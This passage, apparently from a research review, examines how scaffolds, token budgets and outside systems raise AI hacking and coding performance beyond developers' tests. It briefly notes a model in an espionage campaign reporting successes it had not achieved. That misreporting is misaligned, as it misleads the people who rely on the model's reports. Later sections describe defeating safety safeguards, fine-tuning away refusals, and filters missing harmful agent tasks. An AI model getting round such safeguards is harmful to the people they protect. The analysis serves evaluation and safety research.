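The analysis has several confounds. Most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy test. Stronger models usually cost more to run, so a prediction that already includes cost may already reflect part of the model's contribution. A specialised scaffold may also be too closely tailored to its benchmark to help with other work. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the researchers' guidance, and they call the result a first pass.

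The general scaffold is an important limitation because Gundlach and colleagues measured most of the gains relative to it. It makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) shows how much this can lower a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent on the leaderboard with SWE-agent, a scaffold built for repairing software, and 34 percent with the general one. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. These models were recent when the leaderboard tested them, so a poor choice of scaffold can still hide most of a strong model's ability. But a developer measuring how well Sonnet 4.5 repairs software would be unlikely to test it only with the general scaffold.

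### Small differences between good coding agents

In February 2026, METR reported a very different result. Sceptics had argued that METR's time horizon estimates were too low because it tested models in Triframe and ReAct, while programmers used Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more effort into. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its existing measurements.

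To judge whether the differences could be chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. Its earlier, less thorough tests of these products with other models had also found no major improvement.

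The test could have missed a moderate advantage, because METR's time horizons have wide margins of error. It also used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI offered that was trained for that scaffold, although METR doubted that this model would more than double the horizon. Both products are designed for a person who checks in occasionally, whereas METR's agents worked alone. Still, the result rules out, at least for these two models and this kind of task, that METR's simpler scaffolds led it to greatly underestimate the models' ability.

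Other comparisons of coding agents have found similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports runs of three models in three scaffolds. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two.

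Other office work may follow the same pattern. *BankerToolBench* (2026) compares three open-source scaffolds on investment-banking tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The choice of scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of the work and a large effect on how long it took. No scaffold was best for both models.

The gap between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified has narrowed with newer models. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, GPT-4o's scores range from 23.2 to 38.8 percent depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2 to 77.6 percent. Opus 4.5 reached 76.8 percent with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 54 percent for simple scaffolds, but they warned that their forecast left out the new reasoning models.

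The size of the decline depends on the measure. The range between the best and worst scaffolds fell from 15.6 percentage points for GPT-4o to 4.4 for Claude. But compared with the worst scaffold, the best one eliminated about 20 percent of GPT-4o's failures and about 16 percent of Claude's, a much smaller decline. A stronger model fails less often, so the range in points would shrink even if scaffolds still eliminated nearly the same share of failures. The survey also mixes two versions of Opus, and the newer version may account for part of the 4.4 points.

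Contamination is another reason for caution about the newer scores. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of its material in training. A model that has memorized a repair needs little help from its scaffold, so contamination could make scaffolds seem less important than they would be on new problems.

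### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks have produced some of the clearest cases of outsiders beating a developer's own score. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. In December 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, verified a score of 54 percent for a system that the start-up Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro alone had scored 31 percent, and Google's Deep Think version of Gemini 3, which spends more computation on each answer, had scored 45 percent.

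Poetiq's system has the model propose a solution, check it against the example grids and revise it. This improved on Gemini 3 Pro alone but raised the cost per puzzle from less than a dollar to about $31. The system also beat Deep Think, the developer's high-budget option, which cost about $77 per puzzle.

A month later, the independent developer Johan Land reached about 73 percent by combining many approaches in a system built around OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI's best score with that generation of models was about 54 percent. Land's system cost about $39 per puzzle, more than twice as much as OpenAI's, so better engineering and extra computation both contributed to the gain.

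ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, and 99.9 percent on a second harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. These features determine what the model keeps from its earlier moves, which matters in a long game with unexplained rules.

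The 37-point gap came from features OpenAI supplied, not from an outsider improving on the developer's work. An independent tester using only the standard harness would therefore have underestimated what OpenAI's customers could do. The gap also shows that scaffolding can still make a very large difference to one of the strongest models available, on a task its developer has good reason to take seriously.

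### Larger token budgets

A user can also get more out of a model by letting it work for longer, which costs money but requires no new ideas. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this most thoroughly for hacking. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests AISI ran with the security company Irregular, in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

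Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

(30 − 5) / log₂ 25 ≈ 5.4

On this trend, a budget of 100 million tokens would raise the success rate to about 35 percent. The last doubling would take 50 million more tokens to bring the same gain as the first, which took only 2 million. Still, at the limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so a determined user can afford many attempts. The expense is a greater burden for evaluators, who must repeat each of many tasks several times.

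AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers longer attacks on simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. Newer models also did better at the same budget. In a 32-step attack on a company network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a still stronger model, its performance was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

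These gains have so far grown as models improved. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons on hacking tasks at an 80 percent success rate. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the strongest models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. A tester who kept the small budget would underestimate each new model by more than the last, and would also underestimate the rate of progress.

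AISI attributes this to longer tasks needing more tokens. On its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens needed scaled with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. A small token budget did little to lower older models' scores because they would have failed the long tasks anyway, but it cuts newer models off before they finish long tasks they could otherwise complete.

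Testers sometimes keep token budgets small on purpose. AISI limits some of its tests to 2.5 million tokens because recent models otherwise succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models, but the results are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do with one.

Results outside hacking are mixed. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on two software engineering benchmarks, but much larger budgets added almost nothing more on one of them, SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. An agent cannot test a medical answer the way it can test an exploit. Even in hacking and software, newer models did worse than their predecessors on a minority of tasks.

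AISI's measurements are also limited as evidence about scaffolds, because it used simple designs and did not look for the best one for each model. It could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffold that let the model keep working. McFadyen and colleagues also used the same simple methods for every model, because they wanted a lower bound. A better scaffold combined with a large budget might do more than either alone, but none of these experiments varied both together.

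### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies analyze different quantities. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* analyzes the success or failure of individual runs, which depends mostly on how hard each task is. It found that the task explained 32 percent of the variation in its results, the model 2.7 percent, and the scaffold only 0.3 percent. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation than models did, but they used average scores, in which the differences between individual tasks have already cancelled out.

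The choice of scaffold can also make a useful difference while explaining only a small share of the variation in individual runs. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of tasks in one scaffold and 50 percent in another, with equally many runs in each. The variance between the scaffolds is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The choice of scaffold therefore explains only 1 percent of the variation, although it changes the success rate by 10 points. The shares explained by models and scaffolds also depend on which ones the researchers included. Testing three similar models will make the choice of model seem unimportant, and including one bad scaffold will make the choice of scaffold seem very important.

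The size of the gain depends most on the baseline. The largest gaps appear when one scaffold lacks something the task requires or makes the model work awkwardly, as with GPT-4's early scaffold on SWE-bench Lite and the general scaffold on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. METR compared products with its own scaffolds, which already gave the model working tools and a generous budget. Once a scaffold has these, further refinements seem to add little on ordinary coding tasks.

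Many of the studies also report the difference between the best and worst scaffolds, whereas the elicitation gap is measured from the developer's own test result. For Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions, that gap would be as large as 28 points only if the developer had tested in ReAct alone, and there would be no gap among the three scaffolds if it had used the one with a planner, actor and rater. The ARC-AGI-2 results come closer to measuring an elicitation gap, because they compare outside systems with the developers' own published scores. But Google and OpenAI published those scores to show what their products could do on a set of puzzles, and a company may put more or less effort into a dangerous-capability test.

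The type of task explains another part of the difference. Developers have trained their models heavily on coding, where a command line and a simple loop now work well. GAIA requires an agent to combine searches and files, and ARC-AGI-3 requires it to remember what it has learned over a long game. Scaffolds differ more in how they handle these tasks. Hacking resembles both kinds of task, since an agent can test an exploit immediately but may need to keep track of many steps across a network. A null result from coding is therefore weak evidence that scaffolds don't matter for hacking.

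Limits on tokens or messages can make a scaffold that uses more of them look less accurate. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, with almost the same success rate. If the testers had stopped every attempt at 2 million tokens, they would probably have cut off more runs in the second scaffold and concluded that it was less accurate. Pimpale and colleagues set limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens, which may likewise explain part of their 29-point gap.

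Results also depend on whether a study includes the scaffold in which a model was trained. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, Gundlach and colleagues saw exceptionally high scores for Claude models in Claude Code. They suspect that Anthropic trained the models in that scaffold but could not confirm it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in a scaffold made by its developer, xAI, than in SWE-agent. In such cases, the developer's own test may come close to the best result anyone can get from the model.

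The evidence does not support a general rule that the gap shrinks as models improve. It shrinks on a fixed set of tasks once models can do most of them, as happened with Claude on the easier GAIA questions and with successive models on SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators then move to harder tasks, where a strong model may still fail for lack of better tools, memory or time. Dangerous-capability tests are among these harder tasks while a model is near a threshold, because a model that could complete every task in them with a plain loop would already have crossed it.

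## Where have outsiders' systems done more than the developer's tests had shown?

When an outside system beats a developer's test result, it may have revealed a new capability, something nobody could previously get from that model or a comparable one. It may instead reduce the effort needed to do something already possible, so that one person can attack ten companies in the time it used to take to attack one. It may widen access by letting untrained people do what only experts could. Or the system's builders may have supplied the hard part themselves, in which case the result mostly reflects their skill. Only a new capability means the developer's test missed something the model could do, but reducing effort and widening access can also make a released model more dangerous.

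### GPT-5 in a hacking platform

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a system card, the safety report a developer publishes alongside a model. There, OpenAI judged GPT-5 about as capable at hacking as its earlier model o3, and below the company's threshold for high cyber risk. OpenAI had given the model a Linux machine with standard hacking tools. For each of more than 100 capture-the-flag exercises, it made 12 attempts and measured how often at least one succeeded. It also made 30 attempts at each of five attacks on simulated networks, and the main version of GPT-5 completed none of them without hints. OpenAI warned in the card that better scaffolding could raise these results substantially.

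XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, soon had very different results. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the model made the company's platform about twice as effective. The platform provides tools designed for language models, agents that specialise in different kinds of flaws, a coordinator that chooses which leads to follow, and programs that check each exploit. When GPT-5 replaced a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models, the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55 to 79 percent. On live systems listed by HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, the new version broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

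These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and they don't measure what the platform added. XBOW kept the platform the same and changed the model. If *s*(*m*, *h*) is the score of model *m* in scaffold *h*, XBOW reported

*s*(GPT-5, XBOW) − *s*(Sonnet and Gemini, XBOW) = 79 − 55 = 24 points

The platform's contribution would be

*s*(GPT-5, XBOW) − *s*(GPT-5, plain scaffold)

XBOW didn't report how GPT-5 performed in a plain scaffold on the same targets. It also didn't report a score for o3 in its platform, so its results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 and o3 were about equal. The tasks also differed, since OpenAI's exercises included cryptography and reverse engineering, while the flaws XBOW names are typical of websites. A model that had improved mainly at attacking websites would look better in XBOW's tests than in OpenAI's.

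Some independent evidence suggests that OpenAI's own tests missed an improvement. The security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5 before release, and OpenAI published the results in the same system card. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, including several that o3 had failed. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes cases where the model identified the right approach but didn't follow it. A coordinator that sends agents back to promising leads might well correct such failures, so XBOW's explanation is plausible.

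Still, XBOW's platform was already breaking into live targets with older models. GPT-5 made it faster and more consistent, and may have helped it find some flaws it would otherwise have missed. In a single run, the older version found 23 percent of the flaws that the GPT-5 version found. But the GPT-5 version missed 30 percent of the flaws the older version found, so one run doesn't show everything either version could find. The results are better evidence of greater efficiency than of a new capability.

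OpenAI does not appear to have revised its judgement of GPT-5. It added a section on another subject to the model's system card in April 2026, and the card still places GPT-5 below the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cyber capability, but that decision doesn't show that the judgement of GPT-5 was wrong.

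### An espionage campaign, a personal agent and Big Sleep

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had built a scaffold on Claude Code and used it for espionage. The group targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people intervened at a few important decisions in each operation. The model's reports sometimes included successes it had not achieved, so the operators still had to check its work.

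The campaign's high degree of autonomy does not by itself show a new capability, since state hackers were breaking into organisations like these long before language models existed. It does suggest that fewer people could now run more operations at once. Anthropic's account does not show how much the framework added, because it includes no comparison with the same model in unmodified Claude Code. Goemans and colleagues use the campaign to illustrate their argument that complex scaffolds can become more useful as models improve, even while simple tools add less. That may be right, but one campaign with one generation of models is not enough to test it.

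OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in early 2026, mainly widened access. People run it on their own computers and instruct it through ordinary chat applications. They can connect it to models from several companies and give it access to their files and accounts without knowing how to build a scaffold. Its popularity put agents into conditions quite unlike a developer's closed test environment, though it isn't evidence that the models became better at difficult tasks. A model with continuous access to someone's email can do damage there even if the developer's tests missed none of its abilities.

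The model's own developer discovered the gain from Big Sleep, an agent running on a general-purpose Gemini model. In 2024, the agent found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and SQLite's developers fixed it before the faulty code reached an official release. The researchers had narrowed the task considerably by giving the agent recent code changes and asking it to look for related problems. They also thought that a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many unusual inputs, would probably have been at least as effective if built for that target. Finding the flaw was therefore new for a language-model agent but within the reach of existing security methods. It also depended on people who knew which tools a code analyst needs, and a developer's evaluation team may not include such specialists.

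### Can small models match Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The scaffold was simple. A model rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of Mythos then examined the most promising files in Claude Code, with a prompt that essentially asked them to find a vulnerability. A final copy checked the reports.

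AISLE, a start-up that sells a system for finding and fixing software flaws, argued that the system mattered more than the model. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, gave eight small or cheap models the code containing two flaws that Mythos had found. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, in which the operating system copies network data into a fixed space without checking its length. Only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, in which very large numbers wrap round and pass two contradictory checks.

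Fort had already selected the relevant function for the models, so they had not found either flaw by searching a large program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026) points out that the OpenBSD prompt also told them to consider the wraparound. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

A reader then noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had fixed the code. Fort repeated the test with both versions and found that this was common. GPT-OSS-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, called the code vulnerable in all three runs on each version. Its perfect detection score was therefore worthless, since a program that called all code vulnerable would have scored the same.

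Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, tested a simple scanner called nano-analyzer that examines every file in a program. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing on where untrusted data enters. Another call looks for flaws, and several further rounds try to reject false alarms, using text searches across the whole program. The table compares Fort's two tests of the FreeBSD flaw for three models that appear in both.

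| Model | Function alone: flaw found | Function alone: false alarm on repaired code | Scanner: flaw found | Scanner: false alarm on repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The scanner enabled GPT-OSS-20b to tell the two versions apart, even though this meant reading a whole file of 1,653 lines. It did not do the same for Qwen3. Three runs are too few to measure either effect well, and Fort already knew what the flaw was when testing the scanner.

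Fort also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.4-nano. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. AISLE reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. AISLE spent less than $100 in total on model calls for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the comparisons. Carlini and colleagues had spent almost $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which produced several dozen findings. But AISLE's figure excludes the labour of reviewing the results, and Fort did not claim that the scanner had rediscovered the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

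An independent test shows how much that review can matter. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the known flaw at first, but on repeated scans of the affected file, Gemma 4 31B found it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b kept it through review in 11 of 14 further tries. False alarms were the larger problem. Gemma's first run ended with 30 findings, and only one was a real defect. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the list to 5. Given the known flaw, the new stage kept it in all five trials.

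Semgrep, another security vendor, tested five models on the same two flaws without such a system, with eight attempts at each flaw (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). When given the whole file, no model found either flaw reliably, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. When given only the relevant function, Opus and GPT-5.4 explained how the FreeBSD flaw worked in all eight attempts, and Opus identified at least two of the three conditions behind the OpenBSD flaw every time. Narrowing the search clearly helped, but someone still had to know which function to give the models.

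An automated system can do some of that narrowing. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes tests of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenCode, with a workflow that divides code into chunks. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never did. Compared with Semgrep's eight misses, this is a striking improvement for the same model. If the attempts were independent and the two companies counted successes in the same way, the chance that all three successes would fall in Vidoc's group would be

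1 / C(11, 3) = 1/165 ≈ 0.6%

The companies did not run a joint experiment, though, and Vidoc may have set an easier task or applied a looser standard.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Fort's later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, made a narrower claim: AISLE's system matched Mythos at finding unknown flaws but not at writing exploits. The evidence was a count of public security advisories. AISLE and Anthropic each had three for FreeBSD over the same period. In an April 2026 release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, AISLE had five and Anthropic had one.

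Such counts depend on where each company searched and how quickly its findings became public. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic had used Mythos to collect 23,019 candidate flaws, but only 88 had led to published advisories by late May 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or about 91 percent. This rate may not apply to the rest, because Anthropic does its own checks first and then sends the most severe candidates for outside review. Schneier argues in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody can judge whether the showcased examples are representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output.

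The evidence that Mythos has a new capability is much stronger for exploits. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits. This is a developer's claim, but *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites similar results from ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in one or two. Fort asked models to describe exploits but never ran any.

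Mythos also let people without security expertise develop exploits without an elaborate scaffold. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They largely didn't need the expertise that XBOW and AISLE put into their systems.

### What would a proper control look like?

The argument between AISLE and its critics is hard to settle because most comparisons change the model and the system together. Suppose a program contains 20 unknown flaws. A small model finds 2 in a plain scaffold and 8 in AISLE's system, while Mythos finds 9 in a plain scaffold. Without a result for Mythos in AISLE's system, these numbers only suggest that a good system can make up for a weaker model. If Mythos also found 9 in AISLE's system, the system would add nothing to the stronger model. If Mythos found 18, the system would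 help both models, and Mythos would keep a large advantage.

This difference affects how much Anthropic achieves by restricting Mythos. People without access can get much of the same ability from cheaper models if systems mainly make up for weak models. But if systems also multiply what strong models can do, the restriction keeps a more dangerous combination of model and system from becoming widely available. Fort's published tests did not include Mythos, which was available only by invitation.

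*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) supports the idea that systems mainly make up for a model's weaknesses. The study tested how well several models found flaws with a minimal prompt and with a fuller harness. The harness greatly increased the severity-weighted number of flaws found by the weaker models, but made almost no difference to the strongest. The study changed the prompt and the surrounding context at the same time, so it can't show which of them helped.

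Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) found a much larger effect on a strong model. It tested for flaws that let one user reach another user's data. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall, the share of known flaws it found, varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. That range overstates what a good harness adds, because Sol found 24.7 percent of the flaws with the standard prompt but, in one harness, less than the 13.9 percent Mythos found. The test also included Semgrep's own product.

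Mythos came 15th of 17 for recall in the same benchmark, but this ranking is weak evidence of the model's own ability. Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many other kinds of flaws, and scored it by a different method from the rest.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that a system using a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, far smaller than the others discussed here, found all nine flaws planted in a program. The system also included pattern-matching rules, hand-made inputs designed to crash the program, and a step that corrected the labels on the findings. Without these, the same model found no flaw that the testers could confirm with a crash. That standard may be stricter than the one used for the full system, but the full system's success evidently came mostly from human preparation. A proper control would also run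 the rules and hand-made inputs with no model, to check whether the model contributes anything.

A weak model limits what even a good system can do. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested twelve configurations of open-weight models in one harness on reproducing known flaws. Models with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved none of the tasks that separated strong performers from weak ones. Most of the models guessed the right cause early, but only the successful ones could build an input that triggered the flaw. Small models may therefore be much closer to large ones at recognising a flaw than at proving it.

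To compare AISLE's approach fairly with Anthropic's, testers would run Mythos and several cheaper models in both systems, on programs whose flaws were unknown to the systems' builders when they wrote their prompts. They would include repaired copies of the programs to measure false alarms, repeat every run, and have reviewers judge the findings without knowing which system produced them. Each pairing of model and system would get the same total budget, including the cost of human review. A scanner that costs $100 to run but gives an expert two weeks of false alarms to check may be no cheaper than a stronger model that returns ten confirmed flaws.

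## What changes when outsiders retrain a model or get round its safeguards?

The systems built by XBOW, AISLE and others help a model make better use of its abilities. Outsiders can also get round the safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, that developers use to block harmful uses. A company may find in testing that a model could help with an attack, release it anyway and rely on safeguards to keep most people from using that ability. Defeating a safeguard adds to *U*, the set of configurations open to users in the definition of the elicitation gap, so the best result within *U* can jump at once even though the model is no more capable than before.

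### The layers and what they depend on

Companies usually combine several kinds of safeguard, and each works only if people use the model in certain ways.

| Safeguard | What it does | Works only if | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | The weights stay unchanged and the model can recognise the request as harmful | Further training can remove them |
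| Filters | Separate models or rules block harmful inputs and outputs | All use passes through the developer's servers and the harm is visible in the text they check | Users can leave them out |
| Account monitoring | The developer looks for patterns of misuse and bans users | The developer can link one person's activity and has time to act | The developer has nothing to monitor |
| Restricted access | Only approved people can use the model or its riskiest abilities | Approved users follow the rules and protect their accounts | Anyone with a copy can use it |

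Agents can make these protections less effective, because a filter that checks one exchange at a time may find nothing harmful in any of the hundreds of calls that make up a long task, even when the task as a whole is harmful. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that fine-tuning services and access without some of the filters can introduce weaknesses that are hard to correct.

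### Safeguard tests go out of date

A safeguard test shows whether particular testers, with the time, skill and access they had, got the model to help with particular requests by a given date, so it cannot establish that nobody will ever defeat the safeguard.

AISI has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested, so its more useful results are about how much effort this took. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's protections against biological misuse. They needed more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat those of another leading system released six months later.

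The difference reflects what was publicly known as well as how strong the safeguards were. The testers used a public weakness against the first system but had to find a new one in the second. Resisting the known attacks is a real improvement, but the 7-hour figure would fall if someone published the new weakness and the developer did not fix it.

Publication lowers the effort because only the first person has to search. Suppose, borrowing AISI's figures, that a weakness takes 7 hours to discover and 10 minutes to use once someone has described it. The discoverer spends 430 minutes. If 100 other people then follow the description, the average effort is

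(430 + 100 × 10) / 101 ≈ 14 minutes

The later users may also need much less skill, because a novice with a description of an attack wouldn't have to develop it. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the one on the second system.

When users can reach a model only through a company's servers, the developer can fix a weakness after learning of it. AISI works with companies to find and fix weaknesses, and some companies pay outsiders to report them. An old safeguard test may therefore overstate the current safeguards, if someone has since published an attack, or understate them, if the developer has since made repairs. A capability score, by contrast, remains a lower bound on what the model can do as outside methods improve.

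AISI's comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems, and protections outside biology were often much weaker. AISI also measured whether the model complied, which doesn't show that a novice could use the answer. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attacks, and AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences.

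### Safety tests inside scaffolds

Developers often test a model's behaviour by sending it questions directly, although many people will use it inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the two settings by testing six models on social bias, common misconceptions, requests they should or shouldn't refuse, and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion.

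Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop, and another had a critic review the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered each part in a separate model call and combined the answers. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were answers to the sycophancy questions from the wrong version of Gemini.

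The table shows the percentage of direct answers that counted as safe, and how many percentage points that figure changed in each scaffold. Gemini's figures leave out sycophancy.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
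| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Across all models, the share of safe answers fell by 7.3 percentage points in map-reduce and by 0.8 in each of the other two scaffolds. Much of the map-reduce loss arose because most of the test was multiple choice, but the calls that worked on parts of a question usually didn't receive the answer options. Gringras repeated 200 of the questions on five of the models with the options restored. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 in the original map-reduce run, and 186 in map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

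A separate experiment tested question format more directly by having five models answer 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words, for a total of 4,400 responses. Answers in the models' own words scored about 5 points higher on bias, 6 on misconceptions and 20 on sycophancy, but 9 points lower on a test of general knowledge. A program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while another model judged the written ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the scoring.

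The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average over all models barely changed. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 180 transcripts from three models. An instruction to help users check the answers raised one model's score on this to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

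Gringras concludes that testers need to examine each configuration separately. The results support this for the behaviours in the study, but they are weak evidence about protection against serious misuse. Only 125 of the 2,617 questions were requests the models should have refused, and the scaffolds had no web search or other outside tools. Opus 4.6 also helped build the experiment's software, but there was still a map-reduce loss of 5.6 points when Gringras left that model out.

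### Retraining an open-weight model

Outsiders can run a copy of an open-weight model without the developer's filters or monitoring. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or to add skill in a particular subject. The developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded or correct weaknesses in them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible.

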